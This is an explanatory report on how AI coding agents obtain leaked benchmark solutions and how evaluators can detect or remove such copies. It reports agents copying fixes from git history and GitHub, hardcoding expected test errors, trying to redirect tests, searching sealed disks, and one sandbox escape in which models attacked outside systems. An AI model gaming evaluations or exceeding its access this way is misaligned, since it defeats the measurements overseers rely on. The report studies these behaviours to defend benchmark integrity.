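# Detecting benchmark solutions that AI agents took from leaked copies

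## What does it mean to detect a leaked benchmark solution?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks on which researchers and companies score AI systems. Most of these systems are now agents, which are language models that work on a task in many steps by running commands, reading files and editing code. Several of the best-known benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real open-source software. The tasks are therefore realistic, but someone has already solved each one, and the solution is usually public. An agent that finds a copy can submit it, unchanged or reworked, and earn the same score as an agent that solved the task itself. Detecting a leaked solution means establishing that a particular submission came from such a copy.

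### How a repository-based benchmark works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that later benchmarks follow with *SWE-bench*. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue (typically a bug or a feature request), and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

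*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) divides each task into four parts: the text of the issue, the repository before the fix, the fix, and the tests that came with it. The agent receives the issue and the old repository. The developers' fix is the reference solution, or "gold patch" (a patch is a list of line-by-line edits). On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has 438,000 lines, and the reference solution edits about 33 lines.

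When the agent has finished, the evaluator applies its edits and runs two groups of tests that the agent never saw, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass before and after the fix, and catch edits that break something else. A submission has to pass both groups.

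This procedure deliberately does not compare the submission with the reference solution, because a bug often has more than one good fix. Jimenez and colleagues consider the freedom to depart from that solution one of the benchmark's strengths. But without the comparison, the grader cannot detect a copied solution.

*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes many successors, which add programming languages, visual bugs and longer tasks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked. OpenAI helped build it but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because every frontier model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro,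 but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. SWE-bench Pro also draws its tasks from repository history, so the original fixes are public for tasks that come from public repositories.

### What counts as a leaked copy

In this report, a leaked copy is any copy of the reference solution, exact or altered, that an agent can reach during a run. The term does not imply carelessness, since the maintainers published the fix for people to use and ordinary software distribution then spread it.

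The nearest copy of the solution may be in the task's own folder. Git, which most projects use to keep their history, stores every past version of the code, and an evaluator who restores the files to an earlier date can easily leave the later versions in that history. Package managers, which download and install published software, are another source, because any release that came out after the fix contains it. Build directories can hold a compiled or bundled version. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents recovered the original code from packages installed on the same machine, and in some cases from the Python installation that ran the agent.

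Mirrors, forks and vendored copies are further away. A mirror is a duplicate of a repository on another site. One personal code server hosts a synchronised copy of the whole Django web framework, including its *Validators* documentation, so blocking only GitHub does not block access to Django. A fork is an offshoot that other people maintain separately, perhaps with changes. A vendored copy is one project's code placed inside another project. Every installation of the package manager pip includes the Python library requests, and Wang and colleagues found that the only way to keep requests from an agent was to remove pip.

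### Resemblance, exposure and derivation

Asking whether an agent copied can mean asking any of three questions: whether the submission looks like the reference solution (resemblance), whether the agent saw a copy during the run (exposure), or whether the agent made the submission from that copy (derivation). The evaluator wants to know about derivation, which is the hardest of the three to observe.

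A small task from SWE-bench Verified shows that an agent can arrive at the same patch in different ways. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break because a pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. He proposed ending the pattern in `\Z` instead and named the two places to change, and the developers did nearly that. An agent that submits the same two-line change may have followed the advice in the issue. It may also have known the patch from training. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash the task's identifier and asked for the patch, the model reproduced it from memory. Or the agent may have looked up a later release, since Django's current source code contains the corrected line, with double quotation marks where the original fix had single ones. Double quotation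 marks in the submission might hint at the later release, but many programmers and formatting tools use them anyway.

So resemblance alone does little to show that an agent copied a solution. Universities have used a program called Moss since 1994 to find plagiarism in programming classes, but Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity* warns that Moss has "no way of knowing why codes are similar" and that its scores don't prove plagiarism. A person still has to read the code and make the case for plagiarism.

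Exposure alone does not show that an agent took a solution either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, searched its records of SWE-bench Verified runs and found some in which Claude Opus 4 had looked at later commits (saved changes) in the project's history, but in none of those runs had it looked at the actual solution to its issue. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its verdicts on agents' runs. It calls a shortcut "successful" only if the agent obtained hidden information and the information helped. If the attempt failed or turned up nothing useful, the verdict is "attempted".

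An agent cannot derive its submission from a leaked copy without exposure to one, so if exposure was impossible in a run, derivation was too. A submission can resemble a leaked copy even if the agent had no access to one, and an agent that reads a copy and rewrites it thoroughly can submit something that looks quite different.

Courts have long faced this gap in copyright cases. The Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a model jury instruction for US federal courts, describes how a plaintiff can argue for copying by showing both access and substantial similarity. It also lists coincidence, independent creation and a prior common source as other explanations for the similarity. In the Django case, Grosse's report is a prior common source, because the developers and the agent both worked from it. But the copyright test for access is too broad for agents. Under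 the Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, a plaintiff can establish access by showing that the work was widely disseminated. By that standard, nearly every agent with an internet connection has had access to nearly every open-source fix. An evaluator can ask for stronger evidence, since the transcript, the full record of a run, often includes what the agent opened.

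Memorisation needs separate treatment because a model that reproduces a fix it saw in training has not retrieved anything during the run. CAISI distinguishes "solution contamination" at evaluation time from contamination of the training data. Both make the score less reliable as a measure of skill, but they need different remedies, since cutting off the network does not stop a model from reproducing a memorised fix. Deriving a solution from a leaked copy does not imply bad faith. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI work sets aside what the model intended or should have understood. A solution that defeats the evaluator's purpose makes the measurement less valid whatever the model intended.

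### Four kinds of clone

Software engineers were comparing pieces of code long before agents existed, mainly because programmers copy and paste, and a bug in the original has to be fixed in every copy. They call similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types. To illustrate these types, suppose the reference solution to a task is this function, which merges overlapping (start, end) pairs in a list. Given (1, 4), (3, 6) and (8, 9), it returns (1, 6) and (8, 9).

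Version A, the original:

```python
def merge_intervals(intervals):
    # Merge overlapping (start, end) pairs.
    if not intervals:
        return []
    ordered = sorted(intervals)
    merged = []
    start, end = ordered[0]
    for next_start, next_end in ordered[1:]:
        if next_start <= end:
            end = max(end, next_end)
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
            start, end = next_start, next_end
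    merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals by starting point and keeps track of a current interval. If the next interval begins before the current one ends, the function extends the current one to include it. Otherwise, the function stores the current one and makes the next interval current.

Version B, with the names changed:

```python
def join_spans(spans):
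    # Combine spans that touch or overlap.
    if not spans:
        return []
    items = sorted(spans)
    result = []
    lo, hi = items[0]
    for a, b in items[1:]:
        if a <= hi:
            hi = max(hi, b)
        else:
            result.append((lo, hi))
            lo, hi = a, b
    result.append((lo, hi))
    return result
```

Version C, with statements edited and reordered as well:

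```python
def join_spans(spans):
    result = []
    if len(spans) == 0:
        return result
    items = sorted(spans)
    lo, hi = items[0]
    for a, b in items[1:]:
        if a > hi:
            result.append((lo, hi))
            lo, hi = a, b
            continue
        hi = max(hi, b)
    return result + [(lo, hi)]
```

Version D, with a different algorithm:

```python
def covered_ranges(pairs):
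    events = []
    for first, last in pairs:
        events.append((first, 0))
        events.append((last, 1))
    depth = 0
    ranges = []
    for point, closing in sorted(events):
        if closing:
            depth -= 1
            if depth == 0:
                ranges.append((left, point))
        else:
            if depth == 0:
                left = point
            depth += 1
    return ranges
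```

Version D sorts all the starting and ending points and goes through them in order, counting how many intervals are open at each point. It never compares two intervals. A merged range begins when the count rises above zero and ends when it returns to zero. All four versions give the same output as long as no interval ends before it starts.

*A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) gives the standard definitions of the four clone types. Type-1 clones are identical except for layout and comments, so version A without its comment line is a Type-1 clone of A. Type-2 clones may also differ in names and in literal values such as numbers and strings, as in A and B. Type-3 clones have whole statements added, removed or changed, as in A and C. Type-4 clones do the same or a similar job with dissimilar code, as in A and D. A semantic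 rewrite keeps a solution's behaviour or idea but little of its text or structure, so it produces a Type-4 clone.

Only the first two types have clear boundaries. Researchers disagree about how many statements can change before code no longer counts as a Type-3 clone, and *A systematic literature review on source code similarity measurement and clone detection* (2023) adds that there is no single classification and that detection methods may use their own definitions. Some studies do not separate Types 3 and 4. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) uses a combined class, "Weakly Type-3/Type-4", for pairs with a similarity score below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

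Very short matches are often accidental, so detection tools typically ignore anything under 6 to 15 lines or 30 to 100 tokens (a token is a single name, number or symbol), as Svajlenko and Roy report. The interval function is long enough to qualify, but the two-line Django fix is not.

A clone type describes only how two programs resemble each other. Sorting the intervals and sweeping through them once is the textbook method, so two programmers could easily write versions A and B independently. Version D might come from somebody who had never seen A, or from an agent that read A and carefully hid the copying. *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (2023), a study of how programmers reuse code from a question-and-answer site, discarded Type-4 clones because similar behaviour alone hardly shows reuse. An evaluator who does the same will miss any agent that copies a leaked solution and rewrites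 it thoroughly.

### Counting the errors

Any detector will make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is an independent solution that it flags as copied, and a false negative is a copied solution that it misses. In an invented example, 100 submissions have passed their tests, 20 of them derive from a leaked copy, and a detector sorts them as follows:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
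| Derived from a leaked copy | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not derived from one | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Four rates come out of this table, and they differ mostly in what goes underneath the fraction:

- The false positive rate is the share of independent submissions that the detector flags: 4 of 80, or 5%.
- The false negative rate is the share of copied submissions that it misses: 8 of 20, or 40%. Many papers give recall instead, which is the share it catches, here 60%.
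- Precision is the share of flagged submissions that really are copies: 12 of 16, or 75%.
- The false omission rate is the share of cleared submissions that the detector should have flagged: 8 of 84, or about 9.5%.

Precision matters when deciding whether to accuse an agent of copying, but the reliability of a score based on the cleared submissions depends on the false omission rate, which papers report less often.

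Precision and the false omission rate also depend on how common copying is. If p is the share of submissions that derive from a copy, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

false omission rate = p × FNR / [p × FNR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)]

If the same detector, with its 5% false positive rate and 40% false negative rate, checks 1,000 submissions of which 20 are copies, it still catches 12 copies but now flags 49 submissions that are not copies. Precision drops from 75% to about 20%. The false omission rate falls below 1%, even though the detector is no better at spotting copies.

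Published figures for clone detectors also can't be used directly as figures for leak detection. Svajlenko and Roy define a true positive as a pair of code fragments that really are clones. Versions A and B are clones whoever wrote B, so a detector that reports them is correct under this definition even if B's author had never seen A, a case the table above counts as a false positive.

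## How do copies of the solution reach agents, and how often?

The precision of a leak detector depends on how many submissions are copies, so an evaluator needs a rough idea of how often agents find the solution. Where they find it also matters, because different places hold different versions of the code. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort the answers a system finds during a run by location: inside the evaluation environment, on the open web, or behind a security boundary the system has to break. Almost all documented cases of copied code come from the environment and the open web.

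### Later commits in the task's own history

When an evaluator resets a project to the commit before the fix, the later commits tend to stay in its Git history. *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) explains that branches and tags are named pointers to commits, and that moving or deleting a pointer doesn't remove the commit. Git's clean-up routine eventually removes commits that no pointer leads to, but by default it keeps recent ones and any that still appear in Git's record of where the pointers used to be.

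Poolside, a company that trains coding models, ran into this while training its model Laguna M.1 with rewards for passing tests. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much bigger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) traced the gain to later commits in the task images, which are the packaged environments that agents work in. In one task from Ansible, a tool for automating IT work, the agent searched the commit history for a function's name, picked out a later commit that fixed the problem, and read all of its edits.

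The Poolside team found the same leak in the benchmark Multi-SWE-bench. SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder leak. Its images no longer held other branches, but they still had version tags that could lead to the solution.

### The project's code host

Poolside removed the later history from its images, but its agent could still look for the solution on GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code. In a Django task, the agent tried to download the project's history from GitHub and search it for the relevant class, but the download failed.

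Other agents succeeded. In a task from the database Apache Druid, Claude Opus 4.8 queried GitHub for the files that the merged pull request had changed and then reproduced the fix. The results of that query also include the edits themselves. CAISI recorded a similar case with OpenAI's o3, which wrote that it would download the developers' change for "a lesson" and then fetched the latest version of the function it was supposed to repair.

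Blocking GitHub was awkward because Poolside's software needed the site to install dependencies, both when setting up the agent and when grading its work. Agents also have good reasons to visit GitHub, such as reading the source code of a library that the project uses. Adams and colleagues still found the block effective for the SWE-bench family, whose tasks come directly from public repositories.

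### Package releases, web archives and other hosts

With GitHub blocked, agents tried package registries (the sites from which package managers download software), web archives and Bitbucket, another code host. Some of these attempts failed. Adams and colleagues reproduce only one registry attempt, in which the agent tried to download a release of the astronomy library astropy and the command failed. The agent described that release as much older than the code it was working on. The example shows how widely the agent searched, but it isn't evidence that the agent copied a fix.

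CAISI reports a clearer case of an agent using a package release. Its agents had internet access so that they could install what each task required, and o3 installed the latest version of the library it was fixing and read the corrected source code. In other attempts, o3 tried to make the tests load the newer installed package instead of the code it had been asked to fix, but this never worked.

Poolside also saw agents look for solutions to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that do not derive directly from public repositories. In one task, the agent must extract the moves of the text adventure Zork from a video. An agent running GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for the moves instead. The evaluator could not have blocked all network access, because the agent had to download the video from YouTube.

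After closing these routes one at a time, Poolside told the agent not to use online solutions to the task or copy from other parts of the project's history. In early tests, this instruction reduced the copying but did not end it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a similar experience at Alibaba's Qwen team, whose agents tried other GitHub operations when the team blocked certain ones.

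Agents also search for solutions when none are available. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, after removing later commits and blocking the network. Nearly every model still looked for the answer. Typically a model first tried to solve the task, then searched the Git history when it got stuck, then Git's raw storage, and finally the rest of the disk. Ludwig and colleagues likewise found that attempts remained frequent with the network off. Gui's counts probably include some innocent behaviour, because they cover actions a programmer might take for ordinary reasons, such as listing the installed libraries. Still, they suggest that agents can make many attempts to copy a solution in a sealed run without ever obtaining one.

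Sealing also has to cover the installed and compiled copies that Wang and colleagues found inside task images. Even a program that contains no readable source can give an agent a hint. In a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy. That copy worked correctly because the evaluator had built the image after the developers fixed the bug. The agent concluded that a fix already existed, which encouraged it to look for one.

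### Copies of the benchmark itself

An agent can find the solution outside the original project if somebody has republished the benchmark with its answers. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found a run in which the agent came across a page mirroring SWE-bench that showed the hidden tests and the reference solution. In another run, the agent obtained the hidden test files and hardcoded the error message they expected. Comparing that second submission with the reference solution could easily miss the copying, because the agent had copied from the tests.

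Answers to other kinds of benchmark circulate in the same way. Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. Contestants have to find a secret string in each challenge, and many have published explanations of how they found it. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 used such an explanation or the published string to solve a challenge, and one in which o3 did. According to Rogero, Anthropic documented 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research, and two of them succeeded.

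Breaking through a security boundary is the rarest route on record. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sealed environment and attacked other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks. Accounts differ on whether the models were after the answers. OpenAI first said that the attack reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that the models were targeting the scoring system. Angulo and colleagues treat the incident as proof that isolation can fail, but not as evidence of how often, because it was a single event and OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards.

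### Cursor's audit and sealed reruns

In June 2026, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, Cursor) estimated how common retrieval was, using 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. An auditing agent read each task description and full transcript without knowing whether the run had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known answer in 63% of the successful runs.

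In 57% of all 731 transcripts, the model found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix "nearly verbatim". In 9%, it extracted the fix from later commits in the task's own history. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed such commits from their images, but Cursor was using older images. Both percentages count transcripts of failed runs, so they do not add up to the 63%. They are also based on one AI system's judgements of another, and Jain gives no error rate for the auditing agent.

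Cursor also reran the benchmark under tighter conditions. It replaced each project's history with a single commit, restored the original history only for scoring, and blocked all network access except to an approved list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of the older Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than 1 point.

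These drops are much smaller than the audit might suggest. If the audited runs passed at the same 87.1% rate, the model retrieved the fix and passed in about 55 of every 100 tasks, yet sealing the environment reduced the number of passes by only 14. In most of the other 41 or so, the model could apparently pass without looking up the answer. It may have been able to solve those tasks all along or remembered the fix from training. The package registries also remained open and could in principle have supplied a later release. The drop in score is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent copies, because an agent may well copy a fix it could have written itself.

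Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual with more models. Some of the results, with each Claude and GPT model at the highest effort setting listed for it, were:

| Model | Usual conditions | Sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
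| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |

In the Claude family, the drop grows with each new version. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often, but notes that the GPT models do not show the same increase. GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4. The drop can also vary with a model's effort setting. Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high effort and 9.1 at maximum effort.

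Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells Composer 2.5 and promotes CursorBench, its own benchmark built from non-public code. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study, and Jain reports this and disowns the model's standard score on that benchmark. The drops also depended on the prompts, which is a more serious problem for generalising from the study. For instance, attempts to retrieve the answer became more common when Cursor told a model to keep working without stopping.

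### Open and sealed runs on GameLogicBench

Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) also compared open and sealed runs, using *GameLogicBench*, which tests whether agents can program the rules of video games made with the Godot game engine. In 23 of its 72 tasks, the agent works inside an existing project, and 20 of those projects are adapted from public open-source code. In one such task, the working parts of the code that moves a character have been removed and the agent has to rebuild them, so the original file is an obvious thing to copy.

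Che and colleagues tested five configurations, each pairing a model with the software that operates it. They ran each configuration on the 23 tasks once with an open network and once without. They then searched the transcripts for web addresses, search queries and commands, and inspected the results. Four of the five configurations retrieved the original project's source code, and all four solved more of the tasks with the network open. In the transcripts they checked by hand, the researchers found direct reuse of that code.

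This agrees with Cursor's finding, but the comparison is small. With 23 tasks, one extra success raises the score by more than 4 points. When the same researchers ran three configurations three times each on the full set of 72 tasks, the standard deviation between runs was typically about 4 points. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, because agents in sealed runs were told that they had no internet access and should work only from the files provided. The transcripts are therefore better evidence than the scores, because they show agents obtaining and using the code.

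### Why the figures do not form a trend

CAISI's counts from late 2025 are much lower. It examined one run per model on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that o3 had used a newer version of the code to solve 2 of them, or 0.4%. It found no such case for GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. People checked every case that CAISI reported as successful, but CAISI warns that its search tool may have missed others.

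CAISI found retrieval in 0.4% of all tasks, and about half a year later Cursor found it in 63% of successful runs. These figures don't establish that retrieval became more common, because they are shares of different things and the two organisations used different benchmarks, models, prompts and methods of searching transcripts. CAISI was also re-examining old records that it had collected for other purposes, whereas Cursor set out to measure retrieval.

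Results can differ widely even for the same model. Cursor found retrieval in most of its transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8. Gui also tested that model, with three runs on each of 20 tasks, and flagged its behaviour on only one task. In that task, which was about a broken build system, the model looked through installed packages, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui takes this as a sign that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Much of the difference from Cursor's result is probably due to the test conditions, because Gui's agents had no network access and could read files but not change them.

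Angulo and colleagues explain why such figures are hard to compare. Whether an agent picks up the answer during an evaluation depends on the model, the software around it and the access it had in that run, whereas whether a model saw the answers in training depends on the benchmark and the training data and stays the same from run to run. A benchmark's creators therefore cannot vouch for other people's runs, and each published score needs its own record. Such records are rare: among 21 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports in which the tested system could reach outside information, Angulo and colleagues found only one that fully described the controls against it.

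Cursor's comparison of successive Claude models is the best evidence of a rise, because it used the same benchmark and the same two sets of conditions throughout. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and the GPT results do not match it.

### Exact and altered copies

In most of these cases, agents copied the solution with little or no change. Opus 4.8 reproduced fixes almost word for word, and in one run Composer 2.5 found the developers' commit in the project's history and applied it directly. Agents had little reason to change what they copied, since the graders only ran tests. A detector that recognises exact and lightly edited copies would therefore catch most of the copying that these investigations describe.

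None of the studies counts how many copies differed from the reference solution before the agent found them, or how many the agent then rewrote. Some must have differed, if only slightly. An agent that opens the latest version of a file also gets every change the developers made after the fix, so its copy may not match the original patch line by line.

Altered copies, such as a renamed fork or a version in another programming language, are also harder for an auditor to notice than the project's own pull request. They are rare in the published cases, which could mean that agents seldom use them or that auditors seldom spot them.

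Poolside found one case hard to classify. A Terminal-Bench task asked the agent to recreate a program that renders images by tracing the paths of light. The agent searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a small published renderer, on its author's website. Adams and colleagues describe smallpt as an inspiration for the task but not a direct copy of the solution. They were unwilling to call the agent's use of it cheating, because programmers normally relate new problems to solved ones.

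An evaluator can estimate how common exact copying is by auditing a sample of transcripts from the same model under the same conditions. There is no published rate for altered copies, so the precision and false omission rate of a detector for them remain unknown, even if its error rates on test data are low.

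## Can evaluators find renamed and relocated copies before a run?

If an evaluator finds and removes a leaked copy before the run, nobody has to work out afterwards whether the agent used it. But a copy can be in any folder under any name. A search for a package called "django" or a file called `validators.py` will miss a renamed copy, so searching for the content itself works better.

### Searching by hash

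A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's content. The same content always gives the same hash, and different contents almost never do. Git identifies each version of a file by a 40-character hash, and Git's documentation demonstrates this with a very small file:

| File | Content | Hash begins with |
|---|---|---|
| `test.txt` | version 1 | 83baae61 |
| `bak/test.txt` | version 1 | 83baae61 |
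| `test.txt` | version 2 | 1f7a7a47 |

The second row is the same file in another folder. Its hash hasn't changed, because Git computes the hash from the content and a short header that gives the content's type and length, and records file names separately. *Secrets Revealed*, a chapter of an online guide to Git, demonstrates this by having the reader save the word "sweet" under any file name. The hash matches the one given in the chapter. In the third row, one character of the file is different, and the new hash has nothing in common with the old one.

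Git also computes a hash for each folder from the names and hashes of everything inside it. If a folder's hash is on a list of known folders, the evaluator can skip the files in that folder. This reduces the number of lookups needed to check a large code base against an outside collection, which is how *Efficient Prior Publication Identification for Open Source Code* (2022) measures the work such a check takes.

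To search a task image, an evaluator can hash the fixed version of each relevant file, hash every file in the image, and look for matches. This takes one pass over the disk. But Django's current validators file has double quotation marks where the original fix had single ones, so the two versions have different hashes. The evaluator can get around this by using the project's history to hash every version of the file since the fix. An unmodified file from any later release will then match, wherever it is. A fork's copy with an added copyright notice still won't match, and neither will a larger file into which somebody has pasted only the fixed function.

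### Searching for near-duplicates

*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018) notes that a search for exact duplicates misses many files that differ only slightly. To find these near-duplicates, a program has to compare parts of files. *Source File Set Search for Clone-and-Own Reuse Analysis* (2017) splits each file into trigrams (runs of three consecutive tokens). It measures the similarity of two files as the number of trigrams they share divided by the number of different trigrams in either file.

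Comparing full lists of trigrams is slow, so the method estimates the similarity from a small fingerprint. It hashes all of a file's trigrams and keeps only the smallest result. Two files get the same smallest result if the trigram that produced it occurs in both, and the probability of this equals their similarity. Repeating this with many different hash functions and counting how often the results match gives a good estimate.

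The program can save space by keeping only the last bit of each result. Two unrelated bits agree half the time by chance, so if a share m of the bits agree, the estimated similarity is 2m − 1. With 256 hash functions, for example, a fingerprint takes 32 bytes. If 230 of the 256 bits agree, the estimate is 2 × 230/256 − 1, or about 0.80.

At this size, the fingerprints for an image with 100,000 files would take up 3.2 megabytes, and a laptop could compare all of them with a few dozen fixed files almost instantly. Fingerprints for 27 billion files, roughly the size of the largest public code archive, would need about 860 gigabytes. Scanning them all for every query would be wasteful, so large systems use an inverted index, which lists the files that contain each hash.

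*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes how the engine behind the plagiarism detector Moss searches such an index. The engine selects fingerprints from the query by a method called winnowing, drops the most common ones, and looks up the rest, starting with the rarest. Rare fingerprints appear in few files, so the engine has few candidates to compare. SCANOSS, a service that checks code against a collection of open-source software, also uses winnowing. Its customers send only the fingerprints, so an evaluator can use it without uploading a private benchmark.

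Searching for near-duplicates of whole files is particularly awkward for bug-fixing tasks, because the broken file is itself a near-duplicate of the fixed one. The Django fix changed two tokens. In a file of 1,000 tokens, that would affect at most six of the 998 trigrams, so the files before and after the fix would have a similarity of about 0.99. The search would therefore flag the file that the agent is supposed to repair, along with every older release. The evaluator would still have to check each match for the lines that the fix added.

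### The AuraForge image sweep

The most detailed published account of such a search comes from AuraForge, which Wang and colleagues used to build 679 tasks from 344 repositories. Each task removes, or "masks", the code for one feature, and the agent has to write it again. The removed code comes from projects that once had a security flaw, and hidden tests check whether the agent's version works and is secure.

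The fixed code gets into the image because evaluators first build the repository in its fixed state, so that its dependencies install and its build steps succeed. They then roll the source files back to the older version and mask the feature, but the rollback doesn't change files the build has already produced. Python projects can leave copies in a `build/lib` folder, in the folder for installed packages, in a separate environment for running tests, or in pip's cache of downloaded and built packages. JavaScript projects can leave one in `dist`, the usual folder for finished output.

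Wang and colleagues regenerate the fixed content of every masked file and compare it with every file in the image. This finds copies that an evaluator might miss by deleting only the folders on a checklist.

Wang and colleagues then remove any copy that the project's own build or installation produced. They leave copies that belong to a dependency, because they regard these as part of the environment that the agent is meant to work in. The exception is pip, which includes a copy of the requests library. For a task about requests, they accept removing pip if the tests can run without it.

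After each removal, they check that the task still works. The security tests must still fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code, the other tests must give the same results as before, and the command that runs the tests must not have changed. If a removal fails any of these checks, they undo it, so some copies have to stay. They drop the task if the image still exposes the fix.

In every leaky image they examined, the tests ran the agent's code and not the leftover copy, which the agent could only read. They conclude that cleaning the images changes no existing score. This is true of the grading, since a given submission gets the same result either way, but earlier agents might have scored lower in a clean image, without the copy to read.

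Wang and colleagues deleted the Git history rather than searching it for copies of the fix. They had first tried hiding only the commits that contained the reference solution, but a feature usually develops over many commits by different people, and agents kept exploiting the remaining ones.

### What a clean sweep rules out

A search that finds nothing rules out only copies in a form that the search could recognise. Git compresses the files it stores, and the packages in pip's cache are compressed archives, so a program that compares raw files will find nothing in either until it unpacks them. Compiled code and minified JavaScript (shortened to as few characters as possible) no longer resemble the source text, so the evaluator has to remove them because of where they came from, or rebuild them from the fixed source and compare the results. None of these searches would find a copy translated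 into another programming language.

The evaluator also has to sweep the image that the agent will use. The software that operates an agent often includes its own Python installation and packages, and installing it after the sweep can add a copy of the solution. Wang and colleagues had seen agents take code from such installations. For their own runs, they chose mini-swe-agent, which doesn't need to install packages in the task's environment.

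An evaluator can measure how thorough a sweep is by planting copies of the solution in a test image, some of them renamed, reformatted, compressed or compiled, and counting how many the sweep finds. Without such a test, a clean result mostly shows that there were no plain copies. That is still useful, because agents have taken solutions from plain copies in installed packages. If an agent then submits the reference solution word for word in a clean, offline image with no later Git history, the agent probably didn't read it from the disk, and the evaluator can consider other explanations, such as memorisation.

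### Copies in public repositories

Outside the image, there are far more copies than anyone could remove. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) examined 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects and found only 85 million distinct ones, so about four in five files were redundant. *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (Máj, 2023) breaks this down by language and reports that 40% of the Java files and 94% of the JavaScript files were exact copies of others. The JavaScript figure is so high largely because some programmers upload the folder where their package manager keeps downloaded libraries. Each of these folders is a set of vendored copies in a repository that may be unrelated to the benchmark.

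These figures are nearly ten years old, but they are striking because Lopes and colleagues excluded every project that GitHub marks as a fork. GitHub adds that label when somebody copies a project with its fork button. If somebody downloads a project and uploads it as a new one, the copy gets no label and won't appear in a list of the project's official forks.

Hashes can reveal many of these unlabelled forks. A commit's hash depends on the files, the author, the date and the preceding commits, so two repositories that contain the same commit almost certainly share a history. If whoever made the copy discarded the history, the commit hashes no longer match, but the hashes of any unchanged files still do.

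Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, traced copying in this way across almost all of open source. They used World of Code, a research collection that tracks every version of every file across repositories. They treated the first repository to commit a version as its origin and every later one as a copier. At least half of the copied material came from small and medium-sized projects. They also found that studies ignoring small and inactive projects miss almost half of the code that even the largest projects reuse. An evaluator who checks only well-known repositories is therefore likely to overlook many copies. Jahanshahi and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they counted only exact copies of whole files.

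### Software Heritage as an index

An evaluator can start from an existing collection of this kind. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, held over 27 billion different files from 421 million projects by the end of 2025, up from about 4 billion files in 2019 (Software Heritage, 2026). It identifies each file by a hash of its content, so looking up a file takes the same effort regardless of the file's name or the archive's size.

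*Code Scanner* reports which files on a user's computer are already in Software Heritage's archive. A match is expected for a benchmark made from public repositories, because the developers published the fix themselves. The scanner is more useful for a benchmark that is supposed to be private, where a match would show that a solution had leaked.

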